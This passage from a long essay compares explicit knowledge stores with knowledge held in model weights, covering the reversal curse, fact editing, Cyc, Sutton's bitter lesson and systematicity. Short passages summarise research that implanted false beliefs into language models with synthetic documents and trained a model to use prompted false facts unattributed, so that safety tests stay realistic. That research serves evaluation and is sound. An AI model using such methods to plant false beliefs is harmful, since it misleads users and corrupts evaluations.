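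A second problem is that a model's recall of a fact can depend on the order of words in the training text. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. When given the description, which came first in the training sentences, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but when given the name and asked for the description, its accuracy was 0.1%. For facts trained with the name first, the model was no more likely to produce the correct name from the description than a random one.

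Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could name the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since the researchers did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. A knowledge graph avoids the problem because a program can search the same link from either end.

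### What newer models do

For facts from a model's original training, the gap between direct and reverse recall is now much smaller. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, and that letting models think before answering narrowed the gap. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the thirteen models. The paper concludes that the models have stored the association but struggle to recall it in reverse. That seems plausible, although a model that can see the options could also check each one in the familiar direction.

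Whether a model can reverse a newly taught fact depends heavily on the training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found near-zero accuracy on reversals when they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts in one order. They then had a language model generate rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from those facts. Adding these to the training data raised accuracy almost to the maximum. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data in a different way and raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 50%.

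Models trained with these methods may still store a fact as two separate entries, one for each direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports measurements that suggest this happened in models whose training had overcome the reversal problem. If so, anyone who later corrects the fact may have to correct both entries.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the Porto edit, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the models recalled a new fact 97% to 100% of the time. But when the new fact was the middle link in a two-step question, they answered only about 30% correctly. Before any edit, they had answered 51% to 54% of the original versions of those questions correctly.

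Shi traced the failure to where fine-tuning stores the fact. To answer the holiday question, the model has to build an internal vector for "the city where the firm is" and then use it to find a date. It begins to use that vector in its middle layers, but fine-tuning mostly changes processing near the output, where the output words are determined, so the vector still resembles the one for Lisbon. When Shi replaced it with the model's own vector for the new entity and changed nothing else, one model's accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55%. A training method that directly targets this vector reached 62–71%.

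Fine-tuning also damaged neighbouring facts, whereas changing one row of a table leaves the other rows unchanged. Shi tested the models on facts of the same type about other subjects. The models had known all of these facts before the edit, but only 26% to 42% survived. In our example, a model taught that one firm has moved would then misplace most of the others. With the new method, 46% to 66% survived. Damage can also reach facts with no obvious connection to the edit, which *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) attributes to closeness between the model's internal representations of them.

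Shi's tests did not let the models write out intermediate steps. The models were good at each step alone, and a model that first wrote "The firm is in Porto" could then answer a separate question about Porto. So the result probably overstates how often a current reasoning model would get Ana's holiday wrong.

Training can also change a fact in the weights more thoroughly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. For each fact they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. After training on them, the model usually applied the fact in related tasks, including writing code for a smart oven, and defended it in debate. The model held false facts less firmly when they contradicted basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity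 follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. A model-editing method did poorly throughout, though to use it Slocum and colleagues had to break their detailed stories into single-sentence edits.

The claim that explicit knowledge is easier to edit therefore holds up well, in the sense that edits take less work and are more precise. Weights can absorb a correction along with many of its consequences, but this may take thousands of documents, and the engineer then has to check what else has changed.

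### Putting the fact in the prompt

The best reply from the deep learning side is that nobody has to edit the weights, because an engineer can put "The firm has moved to Porto" in the prompt and let the model infer the consequences. Even in 2023, this worked better than methods for editing the weights. Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, and GPT-3 averaged 78% to 90% on their benchmark. Berglund and colleagues found no reversal problem when the fact was in the prompt, and Lampinen and colleagues got nearly perfect reversals of invented celebrity facts when the whole training set was in the prompt.

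This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that knowledge must be in logic before a machine can use it. It is a much weaker reply to Gao and colleagues, because they already count a sentence in a prompt as explicit knowledge. Something still has to store the sentence between sessions and find it when a question depends on it, and retrieval systems, including those that search knowledge graphs, do that job.

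A model may also abandon a fact given in the prompt more readily than one learned in training. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted facts carried over to related tasks, but that the model often abandoned them when challenged. Those facts were false, so the model was right to abandon them, but it would be wrong to abandon a true update, for example by returning to "Lisbon" because a user insisted.

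Facts given in the prompt are easier to attribute than facts stored in weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave false facts to Qwen3-8B and found that when it went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They wanted to remove this habit so that safety tests could place a model in a fictional situation without the model treating it as something it had been told. After they trained the model on documents about 10,000 facts, the share of answers to simple questions that used a new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. So whether a model cites the prompt depends on its training.

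### Rules that contradict training

A model may follow a supplied fact about one firm and still fail to follow an unfamiliar rule through a long calculation. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, a paper presented at a major machine learning conference in 2026, tested this with small computer programs. They gave eleven language models a program, together with formal rules for what each symbol in it does, and asked for the final values of its variables. In one version of the rules, familiar operators exchanged meanings, so that "+" subtracted, "-" added and ">" meant "less than". Consider this program:

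```
x = 7 + 2;
if (x > 6) { x = x - 1; }
```

Under the usual rules, x becomes 9, which is greater than 6, so the program subtracts 1 and ends with 8. Under the swapped rules, x becomes 5, which passes the test because ">" now means "less than". The program then adds 1 and ends with 6.

Another version used characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which few people can read, in place of the familiar symbols. The table gives the percentage of programs that three of the strongest models got right.

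| Programs | Model | Usual rules | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, typically 19 lines | o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| Written by people, typically 19 lines | GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Written by people, typically 19 lines | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Computer-generated, typically 794 lines | GPT-5-mini | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| Computer-generated, typically 794 lines | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 26 | 49 |

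Most models did worse with swapped operators than with unfamiliar symbols, which suggests that the old meanings interfered. They had little trouble with the notation, since nearly all of them could match a formal rule to its description in English. Even with step-by-step reasoning in its answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored 75% under the usual rules and 3% under the swapped ones.

These results are too uneven to support a general claim that learned models cannot follow rules that contradict their training. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely fell on short programs. Notation also mattered, as o3-mini scored 41% on the swapped operators in one formal notation and 63% in another. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The long programs are also hard in themselves, since Gemini failed on almost a third of them even under the usual rules.

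But the study does show a weakness in relying on the prompt alone. A model can understand a correct written rule and still give an answer that doesn't follow it. The researchers got the correct answers by running the programs in interpreters, ordinary software that applies whatever rules it contains, so subtracting at a plus sign is no harder for it than adding.

Methods that put new facts into weights can also fail when the new facts conflict with something the model learned strongly in training. Gao and colleagues cite a test of Doc-to-LoRA, which turns a document into a small add-on network for a language model. The method's accuracy on facts that contradicted the model's training fell from 68% to 16% as the model's original association grew stronger.

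### Reading, checking and citing

Written-down knowledge is easier to inspect than knowledge in weights, though researchers can learn something about what a network stores. Shi compared the vector for a person's country with the vectors for the old and new countries, and found that after fine-tuning it was closer to the new one in only 38% of questions. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates internal vectors into words to see whether terms such as "false" appeared while a model answered. Both methods need access to the network's internal state, and neither produces a list of what the model knows.

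Asking a model directly may not yield a complete account of the knowledge in its weights. *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks* (Jakovác and Telcs, 2026) describes experiments in which general-purpose language models were asked for the exact identifiers of concepts in public ontologies. The models reproduced the identifiers incompletely, and did better on concepts that are common on the web.

Explicit knowledge gives people a fixed statement to check against the world. They can check a model's answers too, one at a time, but those answers can change with the wording of the question. Explicit knowledge can also include its source, although Gao and colleagues point out that a model may cite a document from its prompt even when its answer did not depend on that document.

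### A record that can outlive the model

A bare statement that the firm is in Porto has no date and no source, so a reader cannot tell whether it is still true or who to ask. Gao and colleagues propose that every unit of knowledge should have five parts. For Ana's firm, a record might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Content | The firm is in Porto |
| Form | A link in a knowledge graph |
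| Conditions | From 1 October 2026; head office only |
| Provenance | The firm's announcement of 12 September, entered by an office agent |
| Status | Observed, one independent source, version 2 |

Gao and colleagues want such records to form a knowledge layer shared by many AI agents, including agents that different organisations run on different models. Agents would discover knowledge in documents and in their own experience. The layer would then combine, generalise and correct it, a stage they call internalisation, and other agents would use the results. For example, one agent might learn that when an online checkout times out after payment, it should check the order history before trying again. If that lesson exists only in the agent's weights or private memory, another agent may pay twice before learning it.

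Agents are often replaced within months, and the records are supposed to outlast them. The conditions help because they can separate facts about a website from advice that was useful only to an older model. Permissions could restrict who sees what, and the layer would not have to be one central database.

The layer would also have to follow rules when it changes its own records. It must link every conclusion to its sources and count ten copies of the firm's announcement as one source. When it merges records, it must keep different roles and units of measurement distinct, and when it summarizes them, it must keep known exceptions. If the firm withdraws its announcement, the layer must flag everything that depended on it, including Ana's day off. The small rule base needed the same bookkeeping, but on a much smaller scale.

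Written knowledge is easier to share selectively, which is mostly a practical advantage. Anyone with an open model's weights can copy all of its knowledge at once, but there is no simple way to extract its knowledge of one firm and transfer it to a model with a different design. A text record about the firm can be given to either model or to a person.

The knowledge layer is still a proposal, and the whole system has not been tested. Gao and colleagues describe the right comparison, in which a rival agent has the same underlying model, raw records and budget, and can search and run code. They concede that the rival may do as well on a single question. They expect gains in reuse, in corrections that reach every dependent conclusion, and in transfer to other models. If those gains do not appear, organisations would do better to keep their raw records and let each agent interpret them when needed.

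### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The other half of the deep learning reply is that much useful knowledge has never been in any database. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o conversations between tutors and primary school pupils, including the replies experienced maths teachers would have given to a pupil's mistake. GPT-4o then wrote out the steps the teachers seemed to follow.

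The researchers compared these steps with a three-step guide that an earlier team had drawn up by interviewing expert tutors. Novice tutors who received GPT-4o's steps came closer to the experts' scores than those who received that guide. This result calls for caution because GPT-4o also did the main scoring, although the researchers checked it by having eight experienced tutors rate a sample of replies.

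This supports the view that experts' explicit accounts leave out part of what they know, and that a learned model can pick up some of it from their behaviour. But the novices benefited only because GPT-4o turned what it found into written steps, which they could read without access to its weights. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the knowledge in weights is worth writing down.

### What explicit stores cost

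Somebody has to notice that the firm has moved and change the record. Cyc showed how much work it takes to write such a store by hand, and Wikidata depends on volunteers' continual work. Automatic extraction adds entries with much less work, but it also produces duplicates, contradictions and errors, and a store that only grows becomes less useful. Mistakes can also compound when agents combine unverified entries and save the results as new knowledge. Gao and colleagues expect learned models to do most of this maintenance, but don't estimate what it would cost.

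Gaps and duplicates are easy to miss because queries still run normally. As with the university's table of courses, a count of the firm's employees is right only if the list is complete and nobody appears twice. Cohen and colleagues give a similar warning about their benchmark, which they built from Wikidata, because Wikidata may be incomplete or out of date.

Language models have stale knowledge too, since their training text ends at some date, and their wrong answers may be as fluent as their right ones. A dated record at least lets a reader see that it may be old. But correcting the record doesn't undo what people have already done based on the wrong answer, and until someone corrects it, a rule base will draw conclusions from the error just as it would from a correct fact. If nobody replaces "Lisbon" after the move, both women will have the wrong city and the wrong day off.

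## Why did hand-built knowledge lose to learning from data?

The rule base about Ana's firm has seven lines, and one person can keep it up to date. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tried to write down whole fields of expertise, and then common sense, in the same way. Programs that learned from data later overtook most of this work. That history is the main reason many researchers distrust explicit knowledge, although they disagree about which part of the method failed.

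### Skin diseases and rusty cars

An expert system applies a specialist's knowledge, usually stored as if–then rules, to new cases, as MYCIN did with infections. To build one, a knowledge engineer interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules. Some of these systems performed impressively, but *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) described two problems that held them back. Getting knowledge into the program was laborious, a problem known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The programs were also brittle, meaning that they failed on problems their builders had not foreseen and usually could not detect when a problem was outside their scope.

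*Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on the same project, illustrates brittleness with a program for diagnosing skin diseases. The program's rules are useless outside their domain, and they leave out facts too obvious for a dermatologist to mention, such as that inanimate objects don't get diseases. If someone describes a rusty car with reddish-brown spots that have spread over several months, the program may well diagnose a disease. An engineer could add a rule that excludes cars, but the program might then make the same mistake with a mouldy wall.

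Interviews also missed much of what specialists know. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied knowledge engineers in several laboratories, and Roy summarises her criticisms in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*. The engineers recorded only what experts could consciously report, and did not compare those reports with what the experts did at work. Most systems also relied on a single expert, whose views stood for the whole field. Hiring more engineers would have sped up the writing but would not have fixed either problem.

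### Cyc and the grebe's wings

Doug Lenat thought brittleness and the bottleneck had the same cause. When people meet something unexpected, they fall back on more general knowledge, and expert systems had none. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to write that general knowledge down. Much of it was too obvious to appear in any encyclopedia. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

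Lenat and colleagues saw a place for machine learning, but argued that it had failed to scale up because programs had too little knowledge of the world to build on. With a large enough knowledge base, adding a fact would mostly mean copying a similar one and editing it, and Cyc could do part of that by analogy. For example, given a rule about infiltrators who undermine an enemy from within and an analogy between medicine and warfare, it could propose a medical counterpart to the rule.

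Entering the first facts took a lot of thought. The team found six possible meanings for the statement that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. The wings might be short compared with a metre stick, with other water birds' wings or with the rest of the grebe's body, among other readings. The intended meaning was that grebes have smaller wings for their body size than typical water birds do. The team gave each of the six meanings its own relation and formula. Someone reading the sentence in a bird guide will probably settle on one meaning without noticing the other five.

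In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which quotes archival research by Yuxi Liu, puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The higher estimate of labour was about right, but the team wrote far more than it had expected to need. Lenat had also predicted that Cyc would then start to learn by reading and running its own experiments, but it never did. Liu found no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc, and criticised Cycorp, the company that took over the project, for its secrecy.

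Cyc sometimes drew the kind of conclusion Lenat had hoped for. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc could infer that people who sit next to each other know each other. Its clients included the Cleveland Clinic and the CIA, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. But after thirty years of encoding common sense, staff still had to interview specialists and read documents for each new application to supply the knowledge Cyc lacked.

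Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, defend Cyc as a system that reasons in a very expressive logic in real time and can show every step, and they propose joining it to language models. Outsiders have had little chance to test such claims. Even Wolfram, who admired Cyc as an experiment, never managed to use it, as he recounts in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). The project is therefore strong evidence that a determined team can write common sense by hand for decades without producing a system that learns for itself, but much weaker evidence about how useful the 30 million assertions are.

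### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, offered a general explanation of why such projects lose. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, does not discuss Cyc, but his argument applies to it directly:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so researchers soon have far more of it than when they began a project.
2. Search and learning keep improving as computation increases.
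3. Human knowledge that researchers build into a system helps at first, but later its benefits level off and it even holds back progress.
4. Researchers should therefore build in only general methods for discovering things, and leave the discoveries to the machine.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Sutton supports this premise by saying that researchers have limited time, that they become attached to their own ideas, and that built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but thinks that in practice they usually do.

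Chess programs can use more computation to play better by searching further ahead. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so each further move by either player multiplies the number of positions to search by about 35. Alpha–beta pruning, a standard technique, skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice, which at best reduces the multiplier to the square root of 35, or about 6. If computing power doubles every two years, the program can then search one move further about every five years without anyone having a new idea about chess. A hand-written rule that rooks belong on open files does not improve with more computing power.

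In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using massive search. Sutton recalls that this dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had worked on methods based on human understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded about twenty years later by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost in the 1970s to hidden Markov models. These models represent speech as the output of a sequence of hidden states, with probabilities estimated from recordings. In vision, neural networks that learned their own features replaced programs written to look for edges and simple solid shapes.

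These cases support Sutton's ranking of methods, but the winning systems still used human knowledge and symbols. People designed many of the features Deep Blue used to evaluate positions, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. Its search was also symbolic, because it applied exact rules to explicit positions. So the chess result counts against hand-written rules of good play and in favour of searching a formal representation of the game.

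Language processing followed a similar course. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recounts how some researchers tried to improve statistical machine translation by modelling syntax and meaning explicitly, until neural translation made those efforts unnecessary. In "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google explained that speech recognition and translation had advanced early because people already produce transcripts and translations for their own purposes, so researchers had plenty of examples without paying anyone to label them. Simple models trained on that much data did better than elaborate models trained on less.

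Lenat thought somebody had to write common sense down because authors take it for granted. Language models learned much of it from ordinary text anyway. Few authors state that people must be awake to eat, but many sentences about breakfast depend on that fact.

### Robots without a map, light without an aether

Some critics objected to internal representations of any kind. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot can manage without a central model of the world. His robots combined layers of simple behaviours: the lowest steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors fairly directly, so the robot could sense its surroundings again instead of consulting a stored description. The blog New Savanna (2020) attributes the success of such robots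 to physics, because the world's physical demands on a body force conflicts between behaviours to be resolved.

Brooks's robots showed that a machine can get around a room without a set of statements about it. They are much weaker evidence that a machine can manage without such statements when a task involves things it cannot look at, such as a bicycle that nobody has assembled yet. People also designed the robots' control layers by hand, so the robots don't support Sutton's case for learning.

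Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a different argument against symbolic AI in a 2015 talk at Stanford called "Aetherial Symbols". He compared researchers who wanted symbolic logic in AI to the physicists who believed in the luminiferous aether. Those physicists knew that sound travels through air and waves travel through water, so they wrongly assumed that light needed a medium too. As quoted in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020), Hinton thought the AI researchers had likewise been "misled by compelling but incorrect analogies to the only systems they knew" that could do the job.

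This is a good argument against assuming that a system must contain symbols because it reasons or uses language. But symbols could still be useful, just as glass fibres are useful for directing light even though light can cross empty space.

Some of the opposition has since softened. In an essay, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, accepted that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation but argued that networks can learn it. Marcus replied in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that a system which learns to use symbols is still a hybrid. By that definition, the two sides differ mainly over how much structure people should supply at the start.

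### What people built into AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in 2017 as a program that had mastered Go "without human knowledge". It had learned by playing against itself, not by copying human games. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, lists what its designers had still supplied. The program started with the rules of Go, a representation of the board and a method for using the board's symmetries, since a rotated or reflected position is equally good. It also had convolution, which lets a network recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board, and Monte Carlo tree search.

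The search builds a tree of possible continuations. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that its network rates as promising and uses the rules to work out each new position. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network estimates the chance of winning from there, and the program uses that estimate to update the estimates for every earlier position on the path. After many repetitions, it plays the move it has explored most. The network learned to estimate the chance of winning, but people wrote the procedure that uses those estimates. Marcus (2020) adds that the deep learning components play worse without the search.

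DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had no built-in rules or tree search. Marcus infers that AlphaGo Zero's rules and tree search explain part of its strength, because he assumes the Atari program could not have learned Go as well. That is plausible, but he had no test results to support it.

Later work shows that some of this structure was easier to remove than the rest. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, at Go, chess and shogi. It planned with a learned model of each game instead of the rules, but it kept the tree search. Both the learned model and the search fit Sutton's essay, since the model replaced another piece of human knowledge and he counts search among the general methods. But the continued use of tree search makes it hard to read his lesson as a victory of neural networks over symbolic methods.

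### Where the human work went

Brooks, who had wanted robots to do without central models, was among the first to reply to Sutton. In *A Better Lesson*, he argues that learning moved the human work elsewhere. People choose the network's design and training method, and they use the labels on its training images to encode what they want it to learn.

Brooks's main example is convolution. A detector that looks at a patch of 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights, and a convolutional network uses the same nine at every position. Without that sharing, a picture with 10,000 positions would need 90,000 weights, and the network would have to learn to find the same edge separately at each position. Brooks expected this to make learning require many orders of magnitude more computation. But from 2020, transformers with much less built-in knowledge of images outperformed convolutional networks when they had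 enough training data, which partly supports Sutton.

Brooks wanted researchers to compare the total resources each method needs, including electricity and human ingenuity. He also expected the slowing of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to undermine Sutton's first premise. That expectation has not held up, because developers got more computation by designing specialised chips and buying far more of them. His point about total resources still holds, because a method that wins only after a thousandfold increase in computation doesn't help somebody who needs an answer this year.

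A more direct test of the third premise is to increase scale and see whether built-in knowledge stops helping. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites such a test by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who studied networks that predict the forces on atoms. If a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it. Some networks had this symmetry built in, and others had to learn it from data.

In studies of this kind, error often falls roughly as c × N^(−α), where N is the scale, c sets the starting level and α sets how fast the error falls. A thousandfold increase in scale cuts the error to about 25% of its original level if α is 0.2, and to about 13% if α is 0.3. Sutton's premise implies that networks without built-in symmetry should have the higher α and eventually overtake the others. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that α depended on the design, and that the networks with built-in symmetry kept their advantage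 as they grew.

This is a counterexample, because Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. It may not generalize far, because physicists know exactly how forces behave under rotation, and Cyc's builders had no comparable certainty about grebes.

### Learning what somebody could have told you

Brooks's reply shows that people still supply knowledge, but not whether they should supply it as rules. In "Polanyi's Revenge", a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati argues that they sometimes should. Neural networks made their great advances in tasks such as recognising faces, which people do without being able to say how. Researchers then used the same approach for tasks whose rules people already know. According to Kambhampati, companies even turn their operating procedures into training examples so that a system can learn the procedures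 from them. He compares this to a new employee who refuses all advice and works out the rules by watching colleagues.

He criticises, for instance, a project that learned to solve Rubik's cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. This is partly unfair, since a program can use those rules to generate the examples. Marcus (2020) points out that with OpenAI's robot hand, by contrast, a symbolic algorithm worked out the turns, while the hand learned by trial and error how to make them. Although methods for solving the cube are easy to look up, nobody can write down exactly how fingers keep hold of it.

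Hand-written rules lost in vision and speech largely because both depend heavily on knowledge that people cannot put into words. Go is a mixed case, because its rules fit on a page but strong players cannot fully explain their judgement. By contrast, people made up tax law and a firm's holiday calendar and wrote them down, so learning them from examples can at best recover what the documents already contain.

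### Are language models an example of the lesson?

Language models learn from enormous quantities of data, but people wrote most of it. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked Sutton whether language models were a case of the bitter lesson. Sutton said they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and that they improve as people add more of it. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case in which human knowledge helped at first but eventually lost.

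Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. He noted that models trained further on mathematics problems had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. He added that researchers could have started from human knowledge in every earlier case too, but doing so had always turned out badly in practice.

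In a lecture at MIT, Sutton said it remained to be seen whether an opposing approach would eventually supersede language models (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). He proposed a design called OaK ("options and knowledge"), in which an agent sets its own subproblems, learns ways to solve them and learns what those solutions lead to. He had no large-scale example to show, because neural networks still cannot reliably keep learning without losing earlier skills or the ability to learn new ones.

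Sutton now claims less for the lesson than many of his readers do. He told Patel that it was an observation about seventy years of history and might not hold for the next seventy. He also said that neural networks' success with language had surprised him, because "language seemed different". Marcus, too, had thought language was different. In 2020 he objected that Sutton's examples came from closed domains such as games, and showed that GPT-2, an early language model, lost track of clothes left at a dry cleaner's. Current models handle such questions easily, so this objection is now much weaker.

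Rogers (2026) points out in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that a Go program can generate as many games as it needs, because the rules determine who won. A language model can likewise generate more examples of summaries, but even a better model cannot generate the facts that belong in them. If Ana's firm has moved to Porto, for example, computation alone will not reveal it; a person has to report the move or a machine has to observe it.

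### Who writes the symbols?

Sutton wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". He objects to people supplying the content. His objection applies fully to Cyc and to most expert systems, but much less to symbolic structure that a machine writes, learns or searches over, because more computation can produce more of it. AlphaGo Zero's search tree, for example, is an explicit structure that the program builds itself during play.

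Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, uses this distinction to defend formal logic. He accepts Sutton's history, but blames the cost of human annotators for the failure of logical approaches to language. Experts had to write every grammar rule and dictionary entry, so coverage was limited by the hours they could work. Language models can now draft those entries. In his system, a language model resolves the ambiguities in a sentence and a grammar then translates it into logic. The grammar translated all 33 of his test sentences correctly, but those sentences had no ambiguities left in them. The result shows that the method can work on a small scale, but not whether it will work on ordinary text.

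Cyc cost about $7 per assertion on average. At that price, writing the 5.9 billion links in the machine-written knowledge graphs by hand would have cost about $40 billion, although many of Cyc's assertions are richer than a single link. But *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still describes collecting symbolic knowledge as expensive work for human experts, and automatically extracting it into a chosen format as a challenge.

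Checking may become the new bottleneck. Coppola currently has a person review what the language model writes, which is faster than writing it but still takes human time. He expects an inference engine to take over by testing new statements for consistency and sending back any that conflict. That would catch a record that puts the firm's only office in both Lisbon and Porto, but would miss one that still lists only Lisbon a year after the move, because nothing in the store contradicts it.

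## Can networks without built-in symbols combine known parts in new ways?

Hand-written knowledge lost mainly because people could not write enough of it. Critics of neural networks have long doubted that even unlimited training data would let a network handle new combinations of parts it learned separately, an ability researchers call compositional generalisation. A network learns from particular examples, whereas the rule that people work where their firm is covers any combination of person, firm and city, including those nobody has mentioned before.

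### John and the girl

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, began with an observation about people. No native speaker of English can say that John loves the girl but has no idea how to say that the girl loves John. Somebody who has memorised a phrase book could be in that position, because it is possible to learn one phrase without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn called the property that phrase-book users lack systematicity, and used it to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind:

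1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is what we would expect if thoughts, like sentences, have parts. The two thoughts have the same parts, so a mind that can build one can build the other.
3. A link in a neural network means only that one unit affects another. Nothing in the design requires the two thoughts to share parts, so a network could easily have one without the other.
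4. An engineer could make a network imitate a symbol system. But then the symbols would explain why thought is systematic, and the network would only be the machinery that runs them.

To support the third step, they considered a network with one unit for each person in each role, such as "John as the one who acts". "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would activate the units for John and Bill as the ones who act, the units for Mary and Sally as the ones acted on, and the units for "loves" and "hates". "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would activate exactly the same units, so the network could not tell the two sentences apart. A unit for "the one who loves Mary" would fix this case, but a network that solved the problem this way would need roughly as many units as there are sentences.

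Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that the argument implies that even networks that imitate symbol systems cannot be systematic, although Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that they can. He traced the mistake to their assumption that each concept has a fixed place in the network. If the pattern for John can change with his role, a network can tell the two sentences apart without a separate unit for each. Paul Smolensky's tensor products, for example, do this by combining a vector for a word with a vector for its role.

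Other critics attacked the second step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism reports their point that a programmer can also write a symbolic program that recognises "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) accept this but reply that such a program needs an extra restriction, such as allowing only John to come first. Without the restriction, it handles both sentences. So symbols make systematic behaviour the default but don't guarantee it, and this weaker claim holds despite the objections.

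Goodale and Mascarenhas also stress that the argument was about explanation. A language with two names and one verb has only four sentences. A machine could store them as a list and behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why every speaker of the language knows all four sentences instead of three. No test of behaviour can settle that dispute. But behaviour matters more to engineers, who need to know whether a network can learn to combine parts at all, how much training it needs, and how often it still fails.

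### Jumping twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into an experiment. Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions:

```
jump left          →  LTURN JUMP
jump thrice        →  JUMP JUMP JUMP
jump around right  →  RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP
```

They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on commands the networks had never seen. When they chose the training commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the new ones right. Accuracy was still about 93% when the networks trained on only 4% of the commands, or roughly 840.

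Networks did much worse when training left out a whole kind of combination. In one test, Lake and Baroni trained networks on commands that needed up to 22 actions, then gave them commands that needed 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right, and telling it the correct length raised its score only to 60.2%. In another test, the training data contained "jump" only by itself, along with every kind of command for "walk", "run" and "look". A person who knows what "walk twice" means can work out "jump twice", but the networks failed almost completely. A transformer that the same researchers tested later got 99.27% of these commands wrong.

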